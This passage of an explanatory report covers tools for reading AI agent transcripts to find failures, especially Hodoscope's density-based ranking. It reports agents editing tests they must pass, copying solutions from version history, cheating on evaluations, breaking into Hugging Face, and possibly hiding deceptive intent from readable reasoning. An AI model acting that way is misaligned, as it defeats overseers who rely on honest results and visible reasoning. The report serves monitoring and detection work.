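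The same thing can happen without any training. Two examples are the Codex instruction about goblins and the higher temperature that Pipis and colleagues call a "stopgap" for loops.

The risk is greater with deliberate misbehavior. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) cites work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that suppressing "bad thoughts" in reasoning traces may remove signs of deceptive intent from the readable trace without eliminating the intent.

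### Tools for reading transcripts

The best-known tools of 2025 and 2026 rely mainly on language models to read transcripts, and use simple statistics to narrow the selection. In Docent, from the research organization Transluce, a coding agent writes a script with three kinds of step. A database query selects runs, a language model reads each run and answers a question about it, and another model call groups the answers into categories. Transluce used Docent to find out why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents. Docent selected the tasks where the newer model did worse, then compared failed and successful runs of the same task.

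The queries can also sort runs by any number in their metadata, so a tail sample is easy to draw if someone has recorded the lengths. For large collections, Transluce suggests reading a random selection. In *Welcome to Docent*, Transluce lists comparing checkpoints or training steps as a use of the tool.

Inspect Scout is an open-source alternative with two kinds of scanner. One searches for fixed patterns such as error messages, and the other uses a language model. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes checking the scanners' accuracy against examples labeled by people. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a step-by-step method for using the tool and explains that transcripts can show why an agent fails as well as how often.

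Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing transcripts by more than length. They recommend reading transcripts from tasks where repeated attempts got very different scores, runs that barely passed or failed, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. To cover more transcripts, a reader can look at only the beginning and end of some of them.

Investigators on large cases have had to delegate. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had too many transcripts to check by hand for cheating on evaluations, so it built a system of language-model reviewers. The independent evaluator METR had a similar problem after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) describes more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a message board, along with about 1,300 extremely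 long transcripts. METR had to delegate much of the analysis, and it warns that the help was often unreliable.

### Measured yield against random reading

No published study appears to have measured how many more faults people find by reading outputs with extreme values on a surface statistic, such as length, than by reading outputs at random. Dubois and colleagues note that log analysis strategies in general still need rigorous comparison.

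The closest measurement is for Hodoscope, a tool that ranks agents' actions by how much more common they are in one group of runs than in others. It works as follows:

1. Split each run into single actions, such as one command.
2. Have a language model summarize each action and its purpose in two lines, leaving out file names and other details of the task.
3. Convert the summaries to embeddings and place them on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions are close together.
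4. At each point, subtract the average density of the other groups' actions from the density of the chosen group's actions.
5. Show the reviewer actions where this difference is large, choosing ones that are far apart on the map.

Zhong and colleagues tested it on three sets of coding runs. In two, some agents had looked in a project's version history for the solution, and in the third, some had edited the tests they were supposed to pass. A script identified clear cases in advance, so the team could calculate how many actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first one.

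| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the chosen group | 940 | 26,375 | 4,006 |
| Share that were clear cases | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Readings to the first case, random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Readings to the first case, Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Cases in the first 20, random order | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Cases in the first 20, Hodoscope | 5.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Hodoscope reached the first case 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading. Across the first 20 readings, its advantage was smaller, roughly two to six times, partly because it is designed to move on to other kinds of behavior. Variety alone did not help. When the team kept the spacing between choices but ignored density, it took 11, 149 and 40 readings to reach the first case, more than in random order.

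These figures assume that the reviewer has picked the right group to examine. The method also loses much of its advantage when misbehavior is equally common in every group, and it can miss a behavior that occurs in only a few runs.

The flaw in Commit0 was previously unknown. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the version history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A language-model judge might not have found this kind of exploit. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from SWE-bench, it called the action "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they described the exploit.

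The AUROC figures for length on the airline and retail tasks give a rough estimate of how many failures a reader would find among the longest runs. Suppose that 1% of runs fail, and that the lengths of failed and successful runs follow normal distributions with equal spread. Among runs longer than 99% of the successful ones, about 7% would be failures on the airline tasks, seven times the rate in a random sample. On the retail tasks, only about 0.7% would be failures, so reading the longest runs would find fewer failures than reading at random. Real lengths don't follow a normal distribution closely, and 90% of the runs in the study failed, so the actual yields could be quite different.

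A team can measure its own yield with almost no extra work by recording, for each output someone reads, which ranking or random draw it came from and whether it was anomalous.
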